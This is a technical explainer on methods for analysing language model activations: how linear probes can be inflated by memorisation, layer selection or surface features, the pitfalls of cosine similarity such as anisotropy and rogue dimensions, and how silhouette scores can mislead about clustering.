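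Gao and colleagues compared ordinary splits with grouped ones on two datasets. For CounterFact, a set of factual statements, they kept all statements about the same subject together. Averaged over six models, their probe's accuracy at the best layer rose slightly, from about 84.3% to 85.8%. For the statements about cities, it stayed at about 99.4%. Repeated subjects had therefore not inflated the original scores. One possible reason is that memorizing a subject doesn't help, and may hurt, if it appears in both true and false statements. Repetition is more likely to inflate scores when all the examples in a group have the same label, as when every turn of a conversation is labeled deceptive. Grouping did affect the comparison between methods, shrinking the probe's lead over a nonlinear method on CounterFact from 1.94 percentage points to 0.01.

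Choosing the layer with the best test score also inflates that score. Suppose the labels are random and the test set has 100 examples. Accuracy at any one layer will typically be within about 5 points of 50%, but the highest of 35 independent scores will average about 60%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so in practice the effect is smaller but still present. Gao and colleagues avoid it by choosing the layer on the validation set and reporting that layer's accuracy on the test set. Another option, which Lee used, is to keep the best test score and correct its significance for the number of layers tried.

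Even with these precautions, the probe may be relying on length or some other surface feature. A simple check is to train a classifier on surface features, such as the number of tokens or how often each word occurs, and compare its score with the probe's. If the classifier does just as well, the probe's score is no evidence that it is using anything beyond surface features. A much higher score for the probe is encouraging but not conclusive, especially in small datasets. A classifier based on word counts cannot learn about words missing from its training examples, whereas a language model's activations already reflect similarities between words. The probe may therefore be detecting a difference in wording that the classifier had too little data to learn.

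### Control tasks

Researchers studying much smaller models already worried that probes might memorise their training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined ELMo, a text model from 2018. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from its vector, choosing among 45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Many English words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe can do well by identifying the word and using its memorised tag, even if the vector holds no information about grammar.

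"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to measure how easily a probe can memorise labels for individual words. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears, in training and in testing. The tags follow no rule, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

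| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes did about equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear one learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the activations encode grammar. Even the linear probe predicted 71.2% of the random tags correctly, which shows that a simple probe can memorise a good deal. Making the hidden layer smaller helped limit this memorisation, but dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not.

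Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would explain that layer's slightly higher accuracy on the real task.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in batches and encodes each batch using a probe trained on the earlier ones. Without a probe, each label takes one bit if there are two equally common labels. If the probe learns the pattern from few examples, the total is much lower. A probe that has to memorise every word needs more examples before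 it becomes useful, so it saves fewer bits even if it eventually reaches the same accuracy.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses a prompt in place of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but other experiments in the same paper suggested that it was the most selective. The proposed explanation is that low selectivity can reflect the model's vectors as much as the probe. Vectors that make word identity easy to read also help the probe predict the random tags used in the control task.

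Control tasks guard against memorisation but cannot reveal a confounding feature such as length. Barez and colleagues describe a control task more generally as one that gives random labels to inputs, and they are too generous in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. If true statements are longer than false ones, a probe can read length from the activations and do well on the real task, yet fail on random labels. Its selectivity would be high even though it had learned nothing about truth.

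The random labels must also be assigned to items that recur. In Hewitt and Liang's design, a word keeps its random tag from training to testing, so a probe can memorise the tag. If each statement appears only once and gets its own random label, the training labels carry no information about the test labels. Every probe then scores about 50% on the control task, however much it can memorise, and selectivity is just accuracy minus 50%.

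*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to positions in a text. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will make that run succeed. Copies from early positions succeed more often than copies from late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only by detecting the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between activations and labels.

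The study scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a random successful example gets a higher score than a random unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes scored higher than the control with labels shuffled within positions. The average difference was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which is good evidence that the probes use information besides position.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) trains control probes on labels shuffled between whole sequences. In one task, small networks track parity, which is whether a running count is odd or even. Probes trained on the real parity labels were at least 99.97% accurate, while control probes stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. This rules out position as an explanation, since the shuffled labels kept their order within each sequence. It reveals less about how much the probes could memorise, because memorising labels from another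 sequence would do little to help a probe on new sequences.

### Transfer to new datasets

Transfer is a harder test, in which a researcher trains a probe on one dataset and measures its accuracy, without retraining, on another with the same label but different content. It is harder because a quirk of wording that predicted the label in the first dataset may be missing from the second.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes for truth in medical question answering. Changing the register, meaning how technical or everyday the language is, left the direction learned by the probe largely intact. Negation and a change of corpus (the collection the questions come from) caused failures. Changing the corpus did more damage than changing the register or medical specialty, and probes failed to transfer even between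 two collections of exam questions. Both collections contain the same general kind of question, so the probes had probably learned, at least in part, how true and false answers differ in one particular collection.

The paper also cites mixed results from other studies. In one, probes transferred between similar tasks but not between different families of tasks. In another, probes trained on long answers worked on short ones, but those trained on short answers did not work on long ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for Google's Gemini models perform poorly when the inputs shift to very long texts or to conversations with many turns. High accuracy on one dataset therefore doesn't reliably predict a probe's accuracy on others, even when the label stays the same.

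Marks and Tegmark's arrows from false statements to true ones suggest one reason why probes fail under negation. Where the arrows for statements about cities and for their negations point in opposite directions, a probe trained on one set would tend to label the other backwards and score well below 50%. Where the arrows are roughly at right angles, it would do little better than guessing. In both cases, a new probe trained on the negated statements could still be perfect, because failure to transfer only means that the boundary from one dataset doesn't fit the other.

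Sometimes only the probe's bias is wrong. If all the activations in the new dataset are shifted along the probe's direction, the probe may label every statement true even though true statements still get higher scores than false ones. Accuracy falls to about 50% on a balanced dataset, but AUROC stays high because it depends only on the order of the scores. Reporting both shows whether the direction or only the bias is wrong.

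A probe's direction can also change when the dataset stays the same. Gao and colleagues retrained their probes 20 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the examples, and compared the resulting weights. For a probe with a fixed penalty, the typical cosine similarity between two versions was 0.81 (an angle of about 36 degrees). Tuning the penalty on validation data raised the similarity to 0.90 (about 26 degrees). One probe with high accuracy is therefore not enough to support a claim about a concept's direction.

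### A boundary without groups

Even a probe that passes all these tests does not show that the activations form distinct groups, because a boundary can cut through a single cloud of points. Papageorgiou and colleagues prove their version of Cover's count for points drawn from one round cloud, so none of the separations it counts is between distinct groups.

A probe can predict labels accurately on new examples even when the labels don't correspond to separate clusters. For example, suppose the points form a round cloud in 4,096 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each, and each point is labelled by whether its first coordinate is positive. With enough training examples, a probe's held-out accuracy will approach 100%. But two points with different labels are typically about 90.52 apart, compared with about 90.50 for two points with the same label. The boundary between the labels passes through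 a region as dense with points as any other near the centre.

To look for a gap, a researcher can plot a histogram of the probe's scores on held-out examples. Two humps with few scores between them suggest a real gap along that direction, while a single hump with the boundary through the middle suggests a continuous range. The examples must be held out because training pushes the scores of training examples apart and can produce two humps even from random labels. Even with held-out examples, a dataset of only plainly true and plainly false statements may show a gap that would fill in if doubtful statements were added.

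### When a linear probe fails

A failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent. Suppose that activations form four tight clumps at the corners of a square, and that opposite corners have the same label while adjacent corners have different labels. A line can get at most three corners right, even though the clump an activation belongs to determines its label. A label that depends on distance from a centre causes a similar problem, because the boundary is a sphere. A probe can also fail because it has too few training examples or too strong a regularization penalty, or because the information is at another layer or token position.

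The next step is to train a nonlinear probe on the same activations. *Refit the Probe* did this after linear probes scored only 0.560 and 0.572 at two layers. A probe with one hidden layer scored 0.525 and 0.517, so the linear probes' low scores were probably not due to their flat boundaries. Gao and colleagues also found little benefit from a nonlinear method across their six models and six datasets. At the best layer, it averaged 86.37%, against 86.64% for their linear probe. But at a typical layer, it was often better on the statements about cities, scoring 91.6% against 88.1% in the smallest model, for example. The activations at some layers therefore seem to hold information about those statements that a flat boundary misses.

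A result is harder to interpret when only the nonlinear probe succeeds. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. The probe may then be computing the answer itself from the words of the input. A linear probe can compute much less, which is the main reason to try it first. Even so, its success doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

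## What does cosine similarity measure, and when does it mislead?

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. The angle depends on where the origin lies and on the scale of each axis, so a correctly calculated cosine can still mislead. In many language models, all the activations lie on the same side of the origin, so even unrelated inputs have cosines close to 1. Two concepts can also look either unrelated or opposed, depending on which of two reasonable calculations is used.

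To compute the cosine of two vectors u and v, one divides their dot product by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d·v_d) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96, and the angle is about 16 degrees. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) points out that if both vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 × (1 − cosine). So if a researcher scales all the activations to the same length, cosine similarity and ordinary distance give the same nearest neighbours.

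### Comparing inputs and comparing directions

Researchers use cosine similarity to compare the activations of single inputs and to compare directions. Suppose a model's activations for chemistry questions appear in a plot near those for physics questions and far from those for poems. A researcher can test this pattern by checking whether the average cosine similarity between chemistry and physics questions is higher than the average between chemistry questions and poems.

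A direction is an arrow that stands for a concept, such as Marks and Tegmark's arrows from false statements to true ones. It can be the difference between two group means, the weights of a linear probe, or a feature vector from a method that splits activations into interpretable parts. The cosine between two directions tests whether their concepts are aligned, unrelated or opposed.

A vector shared by all the activations raises every cosine between single activations, but it cancels out when one group's mean is subtracted from another's. The difference between the means, used as a concept's direction, is noisy when the samples are small. For two groups of 100 activations each, in 4,096 dimensions with a variance of 1 per dimension, sampling noise alone gives this difference a squared length of about 4,096 × 2/100, or 82. If the true difference also has a squared length of 82, two independent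 estimates of the direction will have a cosine of only about 0.5. Before comparing two concepts, it is therefore worth splitting each concept's data in half and computing the cosine between the two halves' directions.

### How large is a large cosine?

The random walks described earlier look orderly because random directions in many dimensions are almost at right angles. To see how close to a right angle they come, let u point along the first axis and let v be a random direction of length 1. Their cosine is then simply v's first coordinate. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis differs from the others, so each square averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore

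1/√d

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore more than six standard deviations from zero, and fewer than one random pair in a billion would reach it. The relationship is still weak, because the angle is about 84 degrees and only 1% of the squared length of one vector lies along the other.

The rule that cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of 1/√d assumes that directions spread evenly over all d dimensions, and vectors inside a network rarely do. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) looks for layers whose updates to the residual stream oppose the previous layer's, defined as a cosine below −0.1. In a Llama model with 4,096 numbers per vector, each layer's updates lay mostly within 500 to 800 dimensions. To measure what chance produces, the study compared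 one layer's update for one token with the next layer's update for a different token. These cosines averaged −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033, which is about twice what the rule gives and close to what directions spread evenly over 940 dimensions would produce. A cosine of −0.1 is then about three standard deviations from the average instead of six. That is still unusual, but a study that compares many thousands of pairs will find quite a few by chance.

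### Why unrelated inputs can have a cosine of 0.9

Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared vector with squared length 9 and an individual vector, perpendicular to it, with squared length 1. If two inputs are unrelated, the dot product of their individual vectors is close to 0, so the dot product of the full activations is about 9. Each activation has squared length 10, so the cosine similarity is about 9/10. Subtracting the average activation removes the shared vector, and the cosine similarity falls to about 0.

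If the input-specific parts of two activations have a cosine similarity of c, the whole activations have a cosine similarity of 0.9 + 0.1c. Even if those parts point in exactly opposite directions, the whole activations have a cosine similarity of 0.8, which most readers would take for strong similarity.

This tendency of activations to point in similar directions is called anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it as the average cosine between randomly chosen words in different contexts. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, this average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh wanted to know how much a word's vector changes with its context, and raw cosines would have been misleading. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two occurrences of the same word with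 a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than random words are on average.

Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average cosine from each result. A pair with average similarity then scores zero, but the differences between pairs are still compressed. In the example above, two inputs whose own parts have a cosine of 0.5 have a raw cosine of 0.95. Subtracting the average cosine leaves 0.05, while subtracting the average vector before computing the cosine recovers the 0.5.

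### A few dominating dimensions

A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension, so we can calculate how much each dimension contributes. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) did this for four language models of the time, all with 768 dimensions. In layer 11 of XLNet, one of the four, a single dimension accounted for 99.6% of the average cosine between random tokens. In the final layer, one dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The paper calls these "rogue dimensions".

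If a rogue dimension has a large but constant value, it adds nearly the same amount to every cosine and hardly affects which inputs look most alike. It does more harm when its value varies. Suppose that, after centring, one coordinate has a standard deviation of 30 and the other 767 have a standard deviation of 1. Two unrelated inputs that both have a value of 30 on the large coordinate have a cosine of about 900/1,667, or 0.54. If one of the values is −30 instead, the cosine is about −0.54. The average over many pairs is 0, so Ethayarajh's measure would show no anisotropy, even though one coordinate largely determines the cosines. The spread of cosines between random pairs would reveal the problem, because it would be only about 1/√768, or 0.036, if all 768 coordinates varied independently and equally.

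Timkey and van Schijndel found that variation in the later layers came from very few dimensions. When they removed one dimension from layer 11 of BERT and recomputed the cosines, the new values explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones. They also set individual dimensions to zero while the models ran and measured the effect on the predicted word probabilities. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated the cosine left these probabilities almost unchanged.

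Rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to a token's position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of different texts had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the tokens were, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere, so comparing those activations would mostly have shown the effect of position.

### Measurements on recent models

Newer models are still anisotropic, but the degree varies widely. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measures anisotropy in 21 models, using sentences in ten languages. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) measures it in three models of computer code. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues,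 2026) gives figures for chat models, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last activations of different prompts.

| Model | Activations compared | Average cosine of random pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (base) | Sentences in ten languages, at the layer where the languages overlap most | 0.99 | Holmström and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B (chat) | Last token before the reply in a dialogue, layer 31 | 0.62 | Sun and colleagues |
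| Llama-3.1-8B (chat) | The same, layer 28 | 0.35 | Sun and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B (chat) | The same, layer 28 | 0.21 | Sun and colleagues |
| CodeLlama-7B | Averages over all the tokens of a program | 0.74 to 0.97, depending on the layer | Diera and colleagues |
| Pythia | Last token of a prompt | About 0.8 | *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* |

The two versions of Qwen3-8B differ by almost 0.4, but training for chat is only one of several possible reasons, since the layers, tokens and inputs differ too. Even within one network, the cosine can depend heavily on which vectors are compared. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a non-transformer language model that carries a running state from token to token. The raw states for ten sentences on unrelated subjects, including cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, had an average cosine of 0.9999. The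 model's outputs for the same sentences, averaged over all tokens, had an average cosine of 0.453.

A cosine of 0.7 would be unusually high in the Mistral activations and well below average in those from Qwen3-8B's base version, so no published number can serve as a general baseline. The baseline has to come from random pairs of the same kind of activation, at the same layer and token position.

A model with high anisotropy can still work well, and its activations can still hold a lot of information. In Holmström and colleagues' study, the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models had some of the highest average cosines and were also the best at transferring a skill learned in English to other languages. At the layers where their languages overlapped most, two principal components accounted for 98% of the variance. Linear probes on those two components identified a text's language no better than chance, while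 probes on the remaining dimensions were 96% to 99% accurate.

### Corrections and what they assume

Centring, which means subtracting the average activation, is the mildest correction. It assumes that whatever all the inputs have in common is irrelevant to the comparison. The result depends on which inputs are averaged. For example, Diera and colleagues used the average of all code samples to compare programming languages with one another, but the average of code and English descriptions together to compare code with English.

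Centring can also make two groups look opposed when they aren't. If a researcher has only two groups and subtracts their joint average, the group means end up on opposite sides of the origin, with a cosine of exactly −1, whatever the groups are. With more groups, the effect shrinks but doesn't vanish. For 11 groups of equal size whose centred means have equal lengths, the average cosine between group means is −0.1, so 0 is no longer the value to expect from unrelated groups.

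Centring doesn't change the spread of each dimension, so it doesn't help against a rogue dimension that varies a lot. Standardising does help, because it also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. But this gives every coordinate equal weight, including those that carry little but noise. Standardising also works best when the dominating direction is concentrated in one or a few coordinates. If the direction is spread evenly over all the coordinates, and they all have the same standard deviation, dividing by it leaves that direction as dominant as before.

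Another approach is to centre the activations and then remove the top few principal components. This can correct for directions spread over many coordinates, but it assumes that the directions of greatest variance hold nothing of interest. Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements separated on the first two components, so removing those components would delete the pattern under study. The number of components to remove is also a judgement call, though a common rule is one for every hundred dimensions.

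Whitening goes furthest, rescaling the principal components so that the activations vary equally in every direction. This assumes that a direction with tiny variance matters as much as one with huge variance. Whitening also needs far more examples than dimensions. Suppose a researcher whitens the 354 negated translations in Marks and Tegmark's dataset using only those 354 activations. Because there are fewer activations than the 4,096 dimensions, whitening can make every point equally distant from every other. Every pair then has a cosine of −1/353, about −0.003, regardless of the statements' content.

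Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by checking how well the cosines between words matched people's ratings of their similarity. Standardising was the most reliable, improving agreement nearly everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. Centring alone failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions varied most. Removing seven components failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing each coordinate by its rank within the vector helped in every layer, though often less than standardising. After correction, the last layers agreed with people about as well as the middle ones, so the apparent loss of word meaning in those layers came from using uncorrected cosines.

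Agreement with people's ratings is a suitable test for that question, but may not be for others. A correction may change neighbour-based comparisons very little. Centring changed Holmström and colleagues' measure of how much languages mix among nearest neighbours by only 0.003 on average. Sun and colleagues found that neither centring nor removing up to 25 components helped identify the persona a chat model was playing from cosine-based neighbours, although a linear probe could recover much more information about the persona from the same activations.

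None of these methods is designed to remove a confounding feature of the inputs, such as length. In Diera and colleagues' data, solutions to the same programming problems averaged about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust. Before they controlled for length, the similarity between each programming language and English closely followed code length, with a rank correlation as strong as 0.96 in one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder. They therefore centred the activations and kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters. With both controls, no programming language was central, and high-level scripting languages were closest to English. Earlier studies had pointed to Go, or to C and its relatives, as central.

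### When the scale of the axes is arbitrary

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a more basic problem using simple recommendation systems. These systems learn a vector for each user and each item, such as a film, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Multiplying the first coordinate of every user vector by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every item vector by 10 leaves all these dot products the same but changes the cosines between items.

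Suppose a recommender system represents two items as (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. Dividing the second coordinates by 10 gives (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98. Dividing the first coordinates by 10 instead gives a cosine of −0.98. If the matching coordinate of each user vector is multiplied by 10, all three versions make identical predictions, so the predictions don't determine whether the two items are similar, unrelated or opposed.

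Whether training leaves this freedom depends on how it penalizes large values. Steck and colleagues show that a penalty on the product of the user and item matrices doesn't constrain the scaling at all. For models with as many dimensions as items, one permitted scaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. Penalizing each matrix separately leaves only the freedom to rotate, which doesn't affect cosines. They add that even when the cosines are unique, they aren't necessarily a good measure of similarity in meaning.

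Bouhsine replies that the training method is at fault, not cosine similarity. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, most rescalings are ruled out because they would change those lengths. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scales have already affected their angles. The proof covers less than Bouhsine claims, since it overlooks rescalings that stretch some coordinates and shrink others. For example, multiplying the squared first coordinates of (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) by 1.5 and their squared second coordinates by 0.5 keeps both lengths at 1 but raises the cosine from 0 to 0.5. With many varied items such a rescaling normally doesn't exist, so the advice to fix the lengths during training still holds in practice.

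Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, extends the argument to neural networks. Suppose that a layer produces an activation h and the next step multiplies it by a matrix W. Replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, for any invertible matrix D, leaves the result unchanged. The cosine of two activations u and v becomes

uᵀGv / (√(uᵀGu) × √(vᵀGv)), with G = DᵀD

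The expression uᵀGv is an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. When G is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary dot product. Whitening corresponds to another choice of G.

Cain tried this on two small image classifiers. The changed networks made exactly the same predictions as the originals, but the cosines between activations shifted by 0.13 on average in one and 0.05 in the other. In both, about eight of each image's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same.

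A transformer's residual stream has less freedom than these classifiers. Most current models divide the stream by its length, or something close to it, before each layer uses it. A general D would change those lengths unevenly and so change the model's output. Rotating the whole stream or scaling it uniformly need not change the output, and neither affects a cosine. Cain's argument therefore doesn't make cosines in the residual stream arbitrary, but it shows that we can't justify the ordinary dot product for comparing concepts from a model's output alone.

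Two concepts can appear unrelated or nearly opposite depending on how their directions are computed. Suppose that within each group, activations vary independently along two coordinates, with a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The difference between group means is (1, 1) for one concept and (1, −1) for another, so the cosine between these differences is 0. If the groups are normally distributed, the ideal weights for a linear probe are the difference in means divided by each coordinate's variance, which gives less weight to the noisier coordinate. The weights are then (0.01, 1) and (0.01, −1), and the cosine between them is −0.9998. Whitening, which here divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, gives a cosine of −0.98 between the mean differences.

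The two concepts look unrelated when we compare their differences in means, and almost exactly opposite when we compare their probe weights. Both calculations are right. The difference in means describes where the groups lie, while the probe weights describe how best to tell them apart. Researchers dispute claims that two concepts have orthogonal directions, and anyone who makes such a claim has to specify which vectors and which inner product they mean.

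### Where cosine has a clear meaning

At the very end of a language model, the dot product has a direct effect on the output. The output matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of that row with the model's final state is the token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, writes the logit as a product of three factors:

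logit = ‖h‖ × ‖w‖ × cos(h, w)

Here h is the final state and w is the token's row. The length of h is the same for every token, so it cannot change their order, and the last normalisation step discards the state's original length. The length of w can change the order. If one row has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with the state, and another has length 2 and a cosine of 0.3, the second token gets the higher logit. Ranking tokens by cosine is guaranteed to match the model's ranking only if all the rows have the same length.

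Miyashita also uses the cosine between two rows to measure how far the model treats two tokens as interchangeable. Two rows with the same length and a cosine of 1 would always get the same logit. But tokens can be interchangeable in this sense without sharing a meaning. In Gemma-2-2B, one group of 20 tokens with an average cosine of 0.88 consisted mostly of fragments of old English spelling with the long s. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a group with an average cosine of 0.64 consisted of Korean characters. The tokens in each group probably have similar rows because they occur in the same kind of text.

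Even these cosines are not fully determined by the model's outputs. Adding the same vector to every row of the output matrix shifts all the logits for a given state equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but the cosines between rows change. Centring the rows removes this ambiguity. The final normalisation step also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Moving those weights into the output matrix leaves every logit unchanged but alters the cosines between rows, as in Steck and colleagues' recommendation systems.

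The difference between two rows is safer to interpret. Its dot product with the final state is the difference between the two tokens' logits, which determines how much more likely one token is than the other. Neither change affects this logit difference.

### Groups that differ only in length

Suppose one group of activations has length 10, another has length 20, and all point in the same direction. Any two activations then have a cosine similarity of 1, even if they come from different groups. A linear probe can still separate the groups perfectly with a boundary at length 15, and a plot would show two distinct clumps.

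If the groups are equally large, their average lies at length 15, so centring moves one group to −5 and the other to +5 along the same line. Cosines within each group are still 1, but cosines between the groups are now −1. Researchers who report cosines should therefore state whether they centred the activations, because the same data can show no difference between the groups or the greatest possible one.

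Cosine similarity ignores vector length, and how much information this discards varies from case to case. In the three chat models Sun and colleagues studied, the standard deviation of the lengths was only about 9% to 11% of the average, but in Lee's study of Gemma 3, length accounted for most of the variance at layer 12. Ignoring length is helpful if it reflects something irrelevant but harmful if it carries information about the label.

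The length of a residual stream vector affects how easily later layers can change its direction, even though the normalisation step before each layer removes most of the length from what that layer reads. An update of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 10 turns it by about 6 degrees, but the same update turns a vector of length 100 by only about 0.6 degrees. Two activations with a cosine similarity of 1 but different lengths can therefore point in different directions after the next layer, even if that layer adds the same update to both.

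## What do silhouette scores and other clustering scores measure?

A silhouette score measures how much closer points are to their own group than to the nearest other group. It works best for compact, round groups of similar size in a space with few dimensions. For other data, it can be misleading. An unbroken line of points cut in half gets a high score even though it has no gap, while rings, long strips and groups in thousands of dimensions can score close to 0 even when they hardly overlap.

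### The score of a single point

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, gives each point the score

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the point's mean distance to the other members of its own group, and b is the smallest of its mean distances to the other groups. A score of 0 means the point is as far from its own group as from the nearest other group, and a negative score means another group is closer. A point alone in its group gets 0 by convention.

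Rousseeuw's example uses students' ratings of how different twelve countries were from each other, on a scale from 1 to 9. A clustering algorithm put the United States in a group with Belgium, Brazil, Egypt, France, Israel and Zaire. The average ratings between the United States and those six were 2.50, 4.92, 4.50, 2.25, 2.75 and 5.67, so its mean distance to its own group, a, was 3.765. Its mean distance to the other group (China, Cuba, India, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia) was 6.55, so its score was (6.55 − 3.765)/6.55, or 0.43. India scored −0.04, because its mean distance was 5.96 to its own group and 5.69 to the other one. The average score over all twelve countries was 0.28.

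Researchers often judge this average by thresholds that Baeldung, a programming tutorial site, traces to a 1990 book by Kaufman and Rousseeuw. An average above 0.7 indicates strong structure, and one between about 0.5 and 0.7 indicates reasonable structure. Many people also call scores from 0.25 to 0.5 weak, a label that would fit the countries. These rules of thumb don't account for the number of dimensions or the shape of the groups.

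### Known labels and found groups

The formula needs every point to belong to a group, but the groups can come from any source. A researcher can use existing labels, such as "true" and "false". The score then measures how close activations are to others with the same label, compared with those with a different label. A low score may only mean that the labels don't match the clusters in the activations. If activations form tight clusters by topic, and each topic has as many true statements as false ones, the true and false labels will score about 0.

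Rousseeuw designed the score for groups that an algorithm has found without labels. A common algorithm, k-means, places k centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearest centre. The researcher chooses k, and Rousseeuw suggests trying several values and keeping the one with the highest average silhouette. For the countries, three groups scored best, at 0.33. He also warns that such methods always return k groups, whatever the data. A high score for found groups is weaker evidence than the same score for labels fixed in advance, because the algorithm chose the groups using the same points used to compute the score.

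The adjusted Rand index measures how well found groups agree with labels. It goes through all pairs of points and counts how often the algorithm and the labels agree on whether the two belong together. It then corrects for chance, so that random groups score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. Suppose that there are 100 true and 100 false statements, and that an algorithm finds two groups, each with 90 statements of one kind and 10 of the other. The labels and the groups each put 9,900 pairs together, and they agree on 8,100 of these. Chance alone would give about 4,925, so the index is

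(8,100 − 4,925) / (9,900 − 4,925) ≈ 0.64

If the algorithm had divided the statements by topic, with 50 true and 50 false in each group, the index would be about 0. The index doesn't require groups to be round or compact, but it depends on the algorithm and its settings. A low value can therefore mean that the algorithm missed groups that match the labels.

### An unbroken line that scores 0.63

Suppose that points fill a line of length 2 evenly and a researcher cuts it in the middle. For a point in the left half, at distance x from the left end,

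a = (x² + (1 − x)²) / 2 and b = 1.5 − x

At the left end, a is 0.5 and b is 1.5, so the score is 0.67. The score rises to 0.75 in the middle of the half, where the point is close to everything in its own half, and falls to 0 at the cut. Although the line has no gap, its average score is 2 − 1.25 ln 3, or about 0.63, which is well above the threshold for "reasonable" structure.

Cutting an evenly filled line into more equal pieces lowers its average silhouette score, but the score stays above the 0.5 mark as long as each piece holds many points. The two end pieces still average 0.63, and each inner piece averages 2.25 − 2.5 ln 2, or about 0.52.

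Activations can lie close to a line when one continuous quantity dominates them, as vector length did at layer 12 in Lee's study of Gemma 3. If a researcher split such activations into "short" and "long" vectors, a high silhouette score would not be evidence that there are two distinct kinds of vector. A histogram of the lengths would show whether there is a gap between the two groups.

One outlier can have a similar effect. Rousseeuw describes seven points in the same place and an eighth far away. The seven each score 1 and the eighth scores 0, so the average is 7/8, or 0.88. He advises looking at the individual scores as well as the average. The group sizes are just as informative here.

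### Rings, strips and unequal groups

In *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?*, Teng, Yan and colleagues (2026) simulated 600 points on three concentric rings, with 200 on each. They used an algorithm to divide the points into various numbers of groups and kept the division with the highest silhouette score. That division had 15 groups instead of 3, because cutting the rings into thinner rings and arcs shortened the distances within each group.

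The correct grouping into three rings would have scored badly even if the algorithm had produced it as a candidate, which it may not have. For thin rings with radii of 1, 2 and 3, the calculated silhouette scores are 0.40 for points on the inner ring, −0.16 for the middle ring and −0.19 for the outer ring. With equal numbers of points on each ring, the average is about 0.01. Points on the outer ring score below zero because the opposite side of their own ring is so far away that they are closer, on average, to points on the inner ring.

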